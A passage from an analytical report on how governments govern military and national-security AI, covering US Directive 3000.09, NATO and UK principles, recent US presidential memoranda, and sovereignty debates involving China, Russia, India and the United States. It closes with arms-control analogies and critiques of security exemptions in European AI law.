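These apply to recruitment software as much as to missiles. Weapons are also subject to a stricter text, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy does not prohibit such weapons, contrary to a common belief. The directive requires that designs allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not have to mean manual control, and a commander may decide when, where and why to use a weapon and then let it select its targets. A 2018 US government paper calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" because the right level of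 judgment varies between weapons and settings.

Most autonomous weapons must pass a senior review twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, and that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intends or, if it can't, will stop or ask for instructions. They also require a preliminary legal review, a testing plan and a plan for following the 2020 principles. Before the weapon enters service, it is reviewed again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers then check that the weapon has been tested in realistic conditions, its operators are trained and the legal review is finished. If the algorithms or intended targets change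 substantially, the weapon must go through the whole process again.

The directive has large exemptions. A supervised system that defends a base or a crewed ship by shooting down incoming missiles does not need senior review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for any weapon in cases of "urgent military need". The directive's scope section also excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and every autonomous system that is not a weapon. Software that recommends targets to a human commander arguably falls outside the directive, although the 2020 principles still apply. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole software chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

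Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks of these weapons. Advocates and experts who spoke to Breaking Defense liked the revision because it clarified the procedure without imposing major new limits on development. The two assessments are compatible because the directive requires officials to examine and document their decisions but rules out very little in advance.

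### NATO's principles and British policy

In October 2021 NATO agreed six principles for AI in defence: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Five correspond closely to the American list. NATO added lawfulness, which commits allies to obey domestic and international law, including humanitarian law and human rights law, but only "as applicable". The qualifier matters because allies disagree about how far human rights law applies on a battlefield. NATO's responsibility principle repeats the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and adds that "clear human responsibility shall apply". The revised strategy NATO published in 2024 restates all six principles.

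*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the UK Ministry of Defence's own policy from June 2022, sets out five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Human-centricity comes closest to the civilian ethics texts, because the ministry asks project teams to assess a system's good and bad effects on people over its whole life. On weapons, the policy combines two ideas that often compete in debate. Britain seeks "meaningful human control", the phrase treaty campaigners prefer, but through "context-appropriate human involvement", as quoted by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. The ministry's internal November 2024 directive, JSP 936, refers to "appropriate human oversight". The word "appropriate" appears in the American, NATO and British standards, and in each case the armed forces or their ministry decide what it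 means.

### Traceability in the civilian and military texts

The OECD, UNESCO and the Pentagon all include traceability in their AI principles. The OECD asks those who develop or operate AI to make datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that others can analyse a system's outputs and respond to inquiries. The Pentagon's principle calls for "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedures and documentation". An engineer could probably satisfy much of both principles with the same set of records.

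The texts differ in who may see those records. The Pentagon's version requires "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding of the system. The OECD's separate principle on transparency is also meant to let people harmed by a system challenge its output, and UNESCO's Recommendation says people should be told when an algorithm informs a decision. The military principle contains neither idea and gives a role only to people who work for the department or have its permission.

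Defenders are right that no army can notify a target before a strike, but the principle covers far more people than targets. A family whose house was bombed by mistake might want to know afterwards whether software had chosen it, and a soldier might want to know why a personnel system had recommended somebody else for promotion. Military secrecy is a weaker objection to telling the family and hardly an objection to telling the soldier. Specialists are supposed to be better at drawing these distinctions, and they could have done so in separate rules.

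The military text was ahead of the OECD's in one respect. The Pentagon has required since 2020 that people be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, while the OECD added a provision on overriding or decommissioning dangerous systems only in 2024.

### Who checks compliance

In the United States, the Defense Department mostly checks itself. The working group that supports its senior reviewers is limited to federal employees and serving military personnel. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation also tests weapons, independently of the people who buy them. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

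Congress provides the main outside check, and it has strengthened its position in three successive defence acts. According to the Congressional Research Service, the secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it. The department must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and notify Congress of every waiver.

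These reports go to Congress, and the directive does not require the department to publish its decisions. The public can read the directive's criteria for approval but cannot learn from it how many weapons have passed or whether any has failed.

NATO set up a Data and AI Review Board to help allies apply the six principles. NATO describes the principles as commitments by both the allies and the alliance, and each ally still controls its own weapons. The board is a forum and cannot stop a national programme. Britain has published its method for reviewing the legality of new weapons but does not publish the reviews themselves. An ethics panel advises the ministry but makes no decisions. Many other parties to Additional Protocol I are not known to have a regular review procedure, so the duty in Article 36 is weaker evidence of worldwide control than it appears.

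The US directive does more than the agreements that leave weapons out to get systems reviewed by someone with authority before they are used. It lets three Pentagon officials halt a project, a power that neither UNESCO nor the OECD has. UNESCO also assesses only governments that want its help.

### US doctrine from 2024 to 2026

President Joe Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, known as NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. It covered intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces. The White House released it with a companion framework that listed prohibited uses of AI. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on a person's immigration status. They also could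 not remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Some bans were conditional. For example, agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike if they tested it rigorously and trained people oversaw it. The framework also required agencies to keep an annual inventory of high-impact uses.

The tone changed under President Donald Trump. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department has also called itself since September 2025, issued an AI strategy in a memo from Secretary Pete Hegseth. The memo says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It sets a target of deploying the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release and creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Contracts for AI services must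 permit "any lawful use", a condition at the centre of disputes between AI companies and the department.

Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI among the "blockers" that the strategy sets out to eliminate. The memo is less explicit. It lists testing and certification as blockers, but a later passage on "Responsible AI" redefines the term to mean models without ideological "tuning" and without usage policies that limit lawful military applications. The memo does not mention the five principles of 2020, but it orders officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy, which could affect those principles.

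Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), called Biden's memorandum outdated and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and dangerous dependence on single vendors. The new memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and holds commanders accountable at every level. It forbids national security agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". It has no counterpart to the 2024 list of prohibited uses and does not mention nuclear weapons.

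### What remains in force

| US document | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Five AI principles, 2020 | Apparently in force | Neither 2026 document withdraws them, and the 2023 directive repeats them in full |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | In force in June 2026, with an update due by 3 September | NSPM-11 orders the update |
| NSM-25, October 2024 | No longer in force since 5 June 2026 | NSPM-11 rescinds it by name |
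| Framework with the prohibited uses, October 2024 | Almost certainly no longer in force | NSPM-11 also rescinds "associated guidance", without naming the framework |
| Defence AI strategy, January 2026 | Apparently in force | NSPM-11 does not withdraw it |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | In force, with provision for a classified annex | Its own text |

The hardest question is whether the principles still apply. In March 2026, two months after Hegseth's memo, the Congressional Research Service still described the directive, including its requirement to follow the principles, as current policy. The Department of the Air Force also still listed the Pentagon's 2021 memo on responsible AI on its website that month, but official web pages often stay up after the policies they describe have ended.

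Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update to the directive as still pending in late July. If the Pentagon has since issued it, the new text is not easy to find. The update matters because the principles get their practical force from the directive. Under the 2023 version, reviewers cannot approve an AI weapon for development without a plan for following the principles. If a new version dropped that condition, the principles could remain official policy but no longer block a weapon's approval.

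The principles and the directive are both non-statutory, so on a plain reading the Barrier Removal Board could waive either. However, the directive leaves waivers of its senior review to the deputy secretary. Congress has asked to be told about waivers issued under the directive, but it is unclear whether a waiver from the board would count as one.

### Whether the executive can withdraw its own rules

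The weakness of this approach is that a government can cancel rules it has set for itself. Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, pointed out before Trump returned to office that he could rescind NSM-25 on his first day. Trump rescinded it more than 16 months after taking office, in a single sentence. He did not need a vote in Congress or the consent of another government, and nobody could go to court to defend the old list, because presidential memoranda of this kind normally state that they create no enforceable rights. NSPM-11 contains the same disclaimer.

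Observers disagree about how much this changed. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the US privacy organisation EPIC, accused the new memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) described it as part of a "more cautious, custodial stance" after a period of deregulation. Klare has a point about control of the systems themselves, which the memorandum requires and defines in some detail. EPIC is more convincing on surveillance, because a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law, whereas the 2024 list prohibited some practices that might otherwise have been legal.

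Defenders of separate rules can reasonably answer that those rules don't depend entirely on who is president. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" goes back to the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) and remained in use through changes of president in 2017 and 2021. The first Trump administration adopted the five principles, and the Biden administration kept them and wrote them into the directive. Armed forces also have their own reasons to want weapons that work as intended and stop on command.

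They can also point out that a president can disregard international soft law, such as an OECD recommendation, as easily as rescind a memorandum. The United States is also due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. Extending the civilian texts to defence would not have protected the 2024 list.

A legislature can make the rules more permanent. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the directive into its draft of the annual defence act, including the review process and the standard of human judgment. The Arms Control Association reported that the draft would also require records of how a weapon selected its targets, a means of manual control and a database of failures and near misses. It would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The text largely follows a Democratic bill, but the Republican majority accepted it. The same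 draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. However, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* observed that the bill does not spell out what human judgment would look like.

This answer works better for weapons than for intelligence and surveillance. The weapons rules have a 14-year history, a public text and regular reports to Congress. The 2024 limits on surveillance lasted less than two years, and the Senate committee's draft is less specific on domestic surveillance than several other Democratic proposals. NSPM-11 orders a new governance policy for national security systems but provides for a classified annex for "sensitive" issues. The public can protest when a president cancels a published rule, as EPIC did, but not when the change is in a classified annex.

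The argument is also largely Western so far. NATO has 32 members, while 193 states adopted UNESCO's Recommendation, and most of those 193 are not known to have published comparable rules for their own forces. In those states, the claim that defence has its own rules depends almost entirely on international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict and places few limits on what an intelligence service does at home in peacetime.

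## The view that each state must judge its own security

Some governments and commentators hold that each state must decide for itself what a threat requires. On their view, a government may adopt strict rules for its army, loose ones or none, and no foreign government, international organisation or court may rule on whether its choice was justified. They care more about this than about who writes the defence rules, which is the main disagreement between civilian bodies and people who want separate rules for defence.

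Trade lawyers call a clause self-judging if only the state that invokes it can decide whether it applies. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a state take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". Russia read Article XXI as self-judging when Ukraine challenged Russian restrictions on goods in transit, and the United States, a third party to the case, supported that reading. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel rejected it. The panel held that it could check whether an emergency in international relations existed and whether the measure had a plausible connection to it. It found that Russia had met both conditions. Voluntary AI texts have no such panel, so their carve-outs are self-judging in practice, whatever their wording.

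### The basis of the view

The legal basis for this view is Article 2 of the United Nations Charter, which establishes the sovereign equality of member states and bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within their domestic jurisdiction, except through Security Council enforcement measures. Supporters conclude that nobody may impose a rule on a state's defence. Although this is a good argument against imposed rules, it is weak against rules that states agree to, because states also exercise sovereignty when they bind themselves by treaty.

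A more practical reason is that states distrust their rivals. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, so an international body with real expertise would probably depend on people from one or both countries. Each government could suspect the other of writing standards that suit its own companies, or of using inspections to learn about its rival's systems.

Some governments also fear that rivals will present export controls as ethical measures. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to 28 Chinese organisations, including the face recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii, citing human rights abuses against Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. There was ample evidence of those abuses, but the Chinese government could still conclude that if it accepted an international standard on surveillance, the United States would use that standard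 to justify further restrictions.

The most persuasive argument for this view concerns cheating. Suppose two rival states promise that no weapon will select a target without human approval. The difference between a weapon that complies and one that does not may be a software setting, which neither state can check in the other's weapons. If only one state keeps the promise, it may lose soldiers or a war, and no international body will compensate it. Even a government that dislikes autonomous weapons therefore has a reason to decide for itself whether to use them.

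### China's support for sovereignty and a UN institution

China wants more international rules on AI, including military AI, but on terms that leave each state in control of its defence. Its diplomats submitted the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) to UN talks on conventional weapons. In it, the ministry asks major countries not to seek "absolute military advantage". It also says that people must be able to suspend a weapon system at any time, which on its face is stricter than the American standard of "appropriate" human judgment. But the ministry accepts that countries will go on improving their "legitimate defense capabilities", and does not say who decides which are legitimate. In a working paper on autonomous weapons, China (2022) asked states to "respect all parties' needs to maintain their own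 security".

In November 2022 China took a similar line on civilian AI. Its position paper on ethical governance (China, 2022) calls for ethical systems "suited to their national conditions" and for an international agreement that fully respects each country's practices. The foreign ministry lists the paper among its arms control department's positions, on a page called *Artificial Intelligence Issues*. The list also includes plans for helping poorer countries develop their AI industries, which suggests that Chinese diplomats do not separate civilian AI from security as clearly as the OECD does.

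The ministry set out its position more fully in its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published that October, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It says that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, regardless of size, strength or social system, and that suppliers should obey the laws of the countries they sell to. It opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures", the term Iran had used at UNESCO for sanctions. It also supports UN discussions on an institution to govern AI, with decisions by consensus. China can want a global institution and still insist on sovereignty because, in a body that decides by consensus, it could block any finding about its own security.

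The ministry's *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a submission to the UN on military AI, follows the same pattern. It proposes a system for testing and assessing AI by level of risk, which could in principle involve outsiders. But it leaves states to write their own laws "based on their national conditions" and does not say who would run the tests.

China has since started its own organisation. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026, according to the ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reported that Iran and Vietnam signed two weeks later. The organisation is based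 in Shanghai and is meant to promote cooperation and global governance.

An AI conference opened in Shanghai the day after the signing. Its chair's statement, published in Chinese by Xinhua as *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明（全文）* (2026), lists respect for national sovereignty among the new organisation's basic principles. It also says that AI must always remain under human control and that leading companies should add guardrails to their models, but it does not mention military use. Participants do not sign a chair's statement, so it is better evidence of China's position than of theirs. The founding agreement is not easy to find, if China has published it, so it is unclear whether the organisation may deal with military AI.

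*China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), which the ministry issued the same month, says that countries may choose their own path in AI and warns against "over-securitization", meaning the treatment of ordinary trade and technology as security threats. The 2021 paper also opposed "overstretching the notion of national security". These warnings are hard to reconcile with the view that each state is the only judge of its own security. Under that view, the United States may decide that it needs to keep advanced chips from China, and China needs some outside standard to call that decision excessive. China could answer that a state may judge its own defence but not measures that harm other countries. That distinction is reasonable, but it would also bring many military uses of AI under outside judgment.

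### Russia's strategy and its civilian code

Russia's AI documents are mainly about independence from foreign technology. President Vladimir Putin approved the national AI strategy by decree in 2019 and amended it in 2024. One of its principles is technological sovereignty, meaning a necessary level of independence in AI, achieved partly through a preference for Russian technology. The strategy also lists national security and public order among the aims of AI development, so it does not separate the civilian and security sides.

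Russia's voluntary code of ethics for AI applies only to systems for civilian purposes. Large Russian companies, including Sber and Yandex, signed it in October 2021, a month before UNESCO adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The code's exclusion is clearer than any in UNESCO's text, which Russia wanted to be voluntary, with assessments only on request.

Russia's position in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons is the clearest example of the self-judging view. Russia accepted that people should keep control of such weapons but argued that each state should choose the forms and methods of control. It can therefore endorse human control and still be the only judge of whether its own weapons are under human control.

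### India's autonomy and its civilian record

India calls its foreign policy one of strategic autonomy, meaning that it avoids commitments that would tie it to one bloc. Its best-known refusal is to join the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. Indian governments have called the treaty discriminatory, which is an objection to unequal rules rather than to all outside scrutiny.

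India has endorsed nearly every international agreement on civilian AI. It supported the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement, led the G20 when the group reaffirmed its AI principles in 2023, and co-chaired the Paris summit with France. It has been more careful about military AI. India did not endorse the documents from the first two REAIM summits, and in December 2023 it voted against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, preferring to keep the subject in the Geneva talks, where decisions require consensus.

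India has also tried to avoid choosing between Washington and Beijing. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, told NBC News (*India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*) that India was the country most confidently rejecting the idea of a race between the two. That position gives India a reason to prefer texts that both can accept, even if they require very little.

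### The United States since 2025

The US government rejects global governance of AI more openly than any other major power. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States "totally rejects" it, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. A month later, the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) applied this position to disarmament, calling efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" and saying that governance must respect national sovereignty. It also claims that the United States sets "the global gold standard for responsible military use of AI", and under this view of sovereignty the government does not need to show that anyone else has verified that claim.

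Kratsios (2026) gave the fullest American explanation of this view in a New Delhi speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He argued that governance "must be local" because it has to serve the needs of particular people, and that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and holds back poorer countries. He also worried that centralised control in the name of safety could make tyranny more likely. But he supported some regulation, and wanted Congress to pass a national framework that would protect children and workers, with rules tailored to specific uses and sectors.

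Much of the speech was also a sales pitch. Kratsios defined "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best available technology for the benefit of one's own people, and announced several programmes to help other countries buy it from American companies. He acknowledged that no country can realistically build everything itself. A country that imports chips might still doubt its sovereignty, because its supply would depend on decisions in Washington.

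President Donald Trump has repeated this position twice in recent months. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, he rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He added that the Justice Department would watch the technology closely. Secretary-General António Guterres had told the same meeting that the leading AI countries must share information about emerging safety risks.

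On 19 November Trump spoke to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, and news reports differ on a key word in his remarks. *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by Business Standard, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), an AFP report published by Hürriyet Daily News, quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". The first wording would cover strict domestic laws and the second only international rules. "Globalist" fits better with his September speech and with Kratsios's support for a national framework, but only the text of the remarks would settle it. In both versions he also said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. On the same occasion, President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews,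 *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

That same month the Commerce Department issued a rule that would require data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to obtain US licences. Business Standard reported that the rule was meant to keep China from using American-designed chips in other countries. The administration can defend the rule as a judgment about its own security, but for the five governments it means that officials in Washington decide what data centres on their territory may do. Indonesia and Brazil are founding members of the new organisation in Shanghai, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. The rule may help China recruit other countries, though it cannot explain why these two joined, since they did so before it came out.

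### The refusals in Paris

The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris summit statement of February 2025, but only the American refusal comes close to being an example of the self-judging view.

The US government did not explain its objections to the text in detail. The best guide to them is Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit. He warned against excessive regulation, complained about foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and told other countries that partnerships with authoritarian governments would expose their information systems. These arguments concern industry and China. Vance did not say that the statement would limit the American armed forces, and it could hardly have done so, because it applied only to civilian uses.

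The British government wanted the text to say more. Besides raising national security, its spokesperson said that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance", an objection that does not amount to claiming that outsiders should have no say in the subject. Britain signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity, and denied that it was following the United States. Within days it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits its stated concern about national security.

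The Paris case weakens the common argument that major military powers will sign an agreement if it leaves defence out. The Paris statement left defence out, but the United States still refused to sign because of what the statement might mean for civilian AI. China did sign, and the exclusion may have contributed to that decision, though China's public statements don't show that it did.

### Why both powers endorsed New Delhi

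A year later, the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, Iran, Israel and Ukraine all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The American endorsement was a surprise. As the summit ended, Common Dreams reported that the United States apparently would not endorse the declaration, and Brookings later called its decision to endorse noteworthy after its refusal in Paris.

The text explains much of the change. The version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs does not mention the UN or contain the words "safety", "risk", "governance", "regulation" or "human rights". The Paris statement had called for coordination in international governance and cited UN resolutions, human rights and gender equality. The New Delhi endorsers make no commitments but "take note" of six initiatives, the same weak wording that G20 ministers used in 2019. One initiative is a charter for spreading access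 to AI, "while respecting national laws". Another is a collection of successful uses that other countries can copy. On security, the endorsers recognise the importance of secure systems and of "industry-led voluntary measures".

An American official could accept all of this without conceding any power to an international body. The text also included much of China's own programme, including wider access for developing countries, open-source AI and respect for sovereignty. Neither government had to say anything about its armed forces or intelligence services.

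The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, already included the wording on sovereignty and the repeated use of "voluntary". The final text is almost identical, so the wording was not a last-minute concession to Washington. India may have chosen that language earlier with the United States in mind, but earlier drafts would be needed to show it. A simpler explanation is that India wanted as many endorsers as possible. According to Common Dreams, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that there was already consensus and that "we are just trying to maximize the number" of endorsers. He hoped for more than 80, and the declaration received 92.

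In his speech Kratsios had warned countries against international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". The New Delhi declaration plainly sacrifices nobody's self-determination, so by his own division it seems to be symbolic. Texts with more demanding terms, such as the September and November 2026 declarations on frontier AI, have attracted far fewer governments. The Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* reports that only 35 of 85 countries at the military AI summit in A Coruña endorsed a non-binding declaration, and that the United States and China did not. Supporters of the self-judging view are right that respect for sovereignty attracts signatures, but the New Delhi declaration suggests that attracting them this way can mean giving up most of the content.

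### Arms control as a counterexample

States have let outsiders examine some of their most sensitive weapons. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections a year of each other's nuclear forces. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors watched both countries destroy their declared stockpiles, which Russia finished doing in 2017 and the United States in 2023. India, despite its insistence on autonomy, declared a chemical stockpile under the convention and had destroyed it by 2009.

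Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another member state. The accused state cannot refuse, though it may shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The power is less impressive in practice, since no member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Still, more than 190 states have accepted it, and thereby agreed that they are not the only judges of their own security.

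Supporters of the self-judging view reply that these agreements rested on reciprocity and verification. Each side gave up secrets because it received comparable secrets in return, and inspectors could count missiles and weigh chemical agents. An AI ethics text offers neither, so a government that published an assessment of its military AI under UNESCO's Recommendation would gain no right to see a rival's. AI would also be harder to inspect, because a model is a file that can be copied in secret, and the access needed to test it thoroughly might reveal how it works.

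The history of biological weapons supports this reply. The 1972 convention that bans them has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections, arguing that they would expose American secrets without catching violators. Reciprocal agreements can also collapse. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

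But the reply changes the argument to the claim that a state should accept outside judgment only if its rivals do the same and inspectors can detect cheating. Governments could try to meet those conditions. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), for example, proposed that the chips in large data centres record evidence of how developers train their models, so that inspectors could check it later without seeing everything. Such a system would not reveal every military use of a finished model, but it shows that at least part of the problem is technical.

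The United States and China already accept some of this reasoning. In the October 2025 statement rejecting UN control of AI, the United States called on all countries to "hold violators accountable" under arms control agreements and suggested that AI would increase confidence in those agreements. A month earlier, Trump had proposed an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons. China supports common standards for testing large models. The contents page of *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), published by its State Council Information Office, lists a chapter on leading security governance "in emerging fields". Neither government has offered to let the other inspect its military AI.

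Reciprocity is also a poor defence of carve-outs for surveillance at home. A country that keeps an autonomous weapon out of service may be at a disadvantage against a rival that deploys one, but it gives rivals no comparable advantage when it stops using AI to track its own dissidents, even if they keep tracking theirs. Governments can argue that such systems also catch spies and terrorists, which is sometimes true. But whether that makes a particular programme necessary and proportionate is a question that courts and legislatures in many countries already examine, often in closed session.

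## The view that carve-outs empty the commitments, and the reply

Critics of the carve-outs want courts and legislatures to be able to ask whether any security use of AI is necessary and proportionate. They argue that an agreement that excludes national security removes one of the few occasions to ask that question.

Most of these critics are human rights organisations and lawyers who followed the talks on the Council of Europe's AI treaty, so they write mainly about binding law. The Council's Conference of International Non-Governmental Organisations (CINGO) sets out their legal case in a position paper, *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI*. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) represented CINGO in the drafting committee and lists Access Now and AlgorithmWatch among the paper's endorsers.

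In early 2024 about 50 organisations and several academic lawyers, including Douwe Korff, Natali Helberger and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, signed the *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators*, published by ARTICLE 19, a London group that defends free expression. The letter warned of a "hollowed-out Convention", though mainly in reference to the exclusion of private companies. On security, it argued that nothing justifies unconditionally waiving the usual safeguards.

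### How a carve-out would empty a commitment

The argument begins with the claim that armies and security services can do more harm with AI than civilian bodies can. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Icelandic parliamentarian Ævarsdóttir (2024) reproduced a warning from Europe's national human rights institutions that security uses of AI could affect privacy, free expression, assembly and movement.

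It is hard to establish how often this happens. Statewatch's *Cop out*, a report on AI in European policing and border control, describes the development of security AI as "largely hidden from public view". Critics object to this secrecy, but it also prevents them from showing what share of the serious harm comes from exempt uses. Civilian bodies can also cause serious harm. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm in a campaign against benefit fraud that wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents. A text with a security carve-out would still cover that case, so it is not literally empty.

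Critics also object that each government decides what counts as national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice defined it as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. EU law describes public security, which includes much ordinary police work, in very similar terms. Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) explains that the court separates the two mainly by how serious and immediate the threat is. A developer cannot know how serious or immediate a threat will be when it puts a product on sale.

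EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough*, from a European network of digital rights groups, describes how authorities could cite national security to put a protest under AI surveillance and so avoid the stricter rules for police. EU judges can at least review such a claim, and they have long interpreted security exceptions narrowly. No court interprets the UNESCO or OECD texts, so a government that stretches the meaning of national security under them faces only criticism.

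Contractors and shared systems can extend the carve-out into civilian life. Under Recital 24 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the exclusion for military, defence and national security purposes applies to private as well as public entities. ECNL (2022) asked whether an early draft covered a system that a company develops on its own initiative to sell only to armed forces. The final act exempts any system placed on the market exclusively for those purposes, so such a system appears to be exempt.

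The technology sometimes spreads beyond its first users. EDRi has described how surveillance tools for detecting terrorists were later used to monitor street activism and compliance with pandemic rules. Babická and Giacomin (2024), of the International Commission of Jurists, make the same point in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* about military inventions that later find civilian uses. The EU act partly addresses this by requiring a system to comply once the police use it too, but by then its designers have already chosen the training data and decided which errors to tolerate.

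Finally, critics argue that a government gets credit for signing a text that exempts its most dangerous systems. After the Council of Europe adopted its treaty, ECNL's *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* (2024) called it an "(empty) eggshell". This part of the argument has the least evidence, since nobody has measured how much signing improves a government's reputation. The treaty's exemptions also drew public criticism from the start, which presumably reduced the benefit.

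### Restriction compared with exclusion

The critics' main legal argument is that human rights treaties already cover national security without exempting it. Under Articles 8, 10 and 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may limit privacy, expression and assembly to protect national security. The limit must have a basis in law and be necessary in a democratic society, which judges interpret as also requiring it to be proportionate to its aim. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, sets similar conditions for several rights.

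A state can still win under these rules. CINGO accepts that the European Court of Human Rights allows national authorities a "margin of appreciation", or some room to strike the balance themselves. But the court sets the limits. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), it accepted that Britain could intercept communications in bulk but found its safeguards inadequate. When an agreement excludes national security from its scope, nobody applies such tests under that agreement.

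CINGO therefore proposed two alternatives for the Council of Europe's treaty. The drafters could leave national security out of the text, so that national courts would weigh it as they do in other human rights cases, or they could name it only as a ground for restrictions that are lawful, necessary and proportionate. Silence can also keep security outside an agreement, but it works differently in a human rights treaty, where courts are used to balancing rights against security, than in the OECD's principles, where no court is involved.

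Ævarsdóttir drafted a version of the second alternative for the Council's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE). Under her wording, a party "may restrict" the treaty's application where an activity is necessary to protect its security or defence interests and respects international law. She also wanted to delete the separate exclusion for national defence. PACE unanimously approved an opinion based on her report, but governments kept both exclusions.

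Defenders of the exclusions can answer that other law still applies. Article 3 of the treaty exempts security activities on the understanding that they are consistent with human rights obligations. Babická and Giacomin agree that the European convention still applies to defence, and point out that its provision for suspending some rights in wartime would make little sense if it did not. CINGO had anticipated this answer. The European convention does not bind the United States, Canada or Japan, which all took part in the talks. Those countries are parties to the UN covenant, but no international court can enforce it against them.

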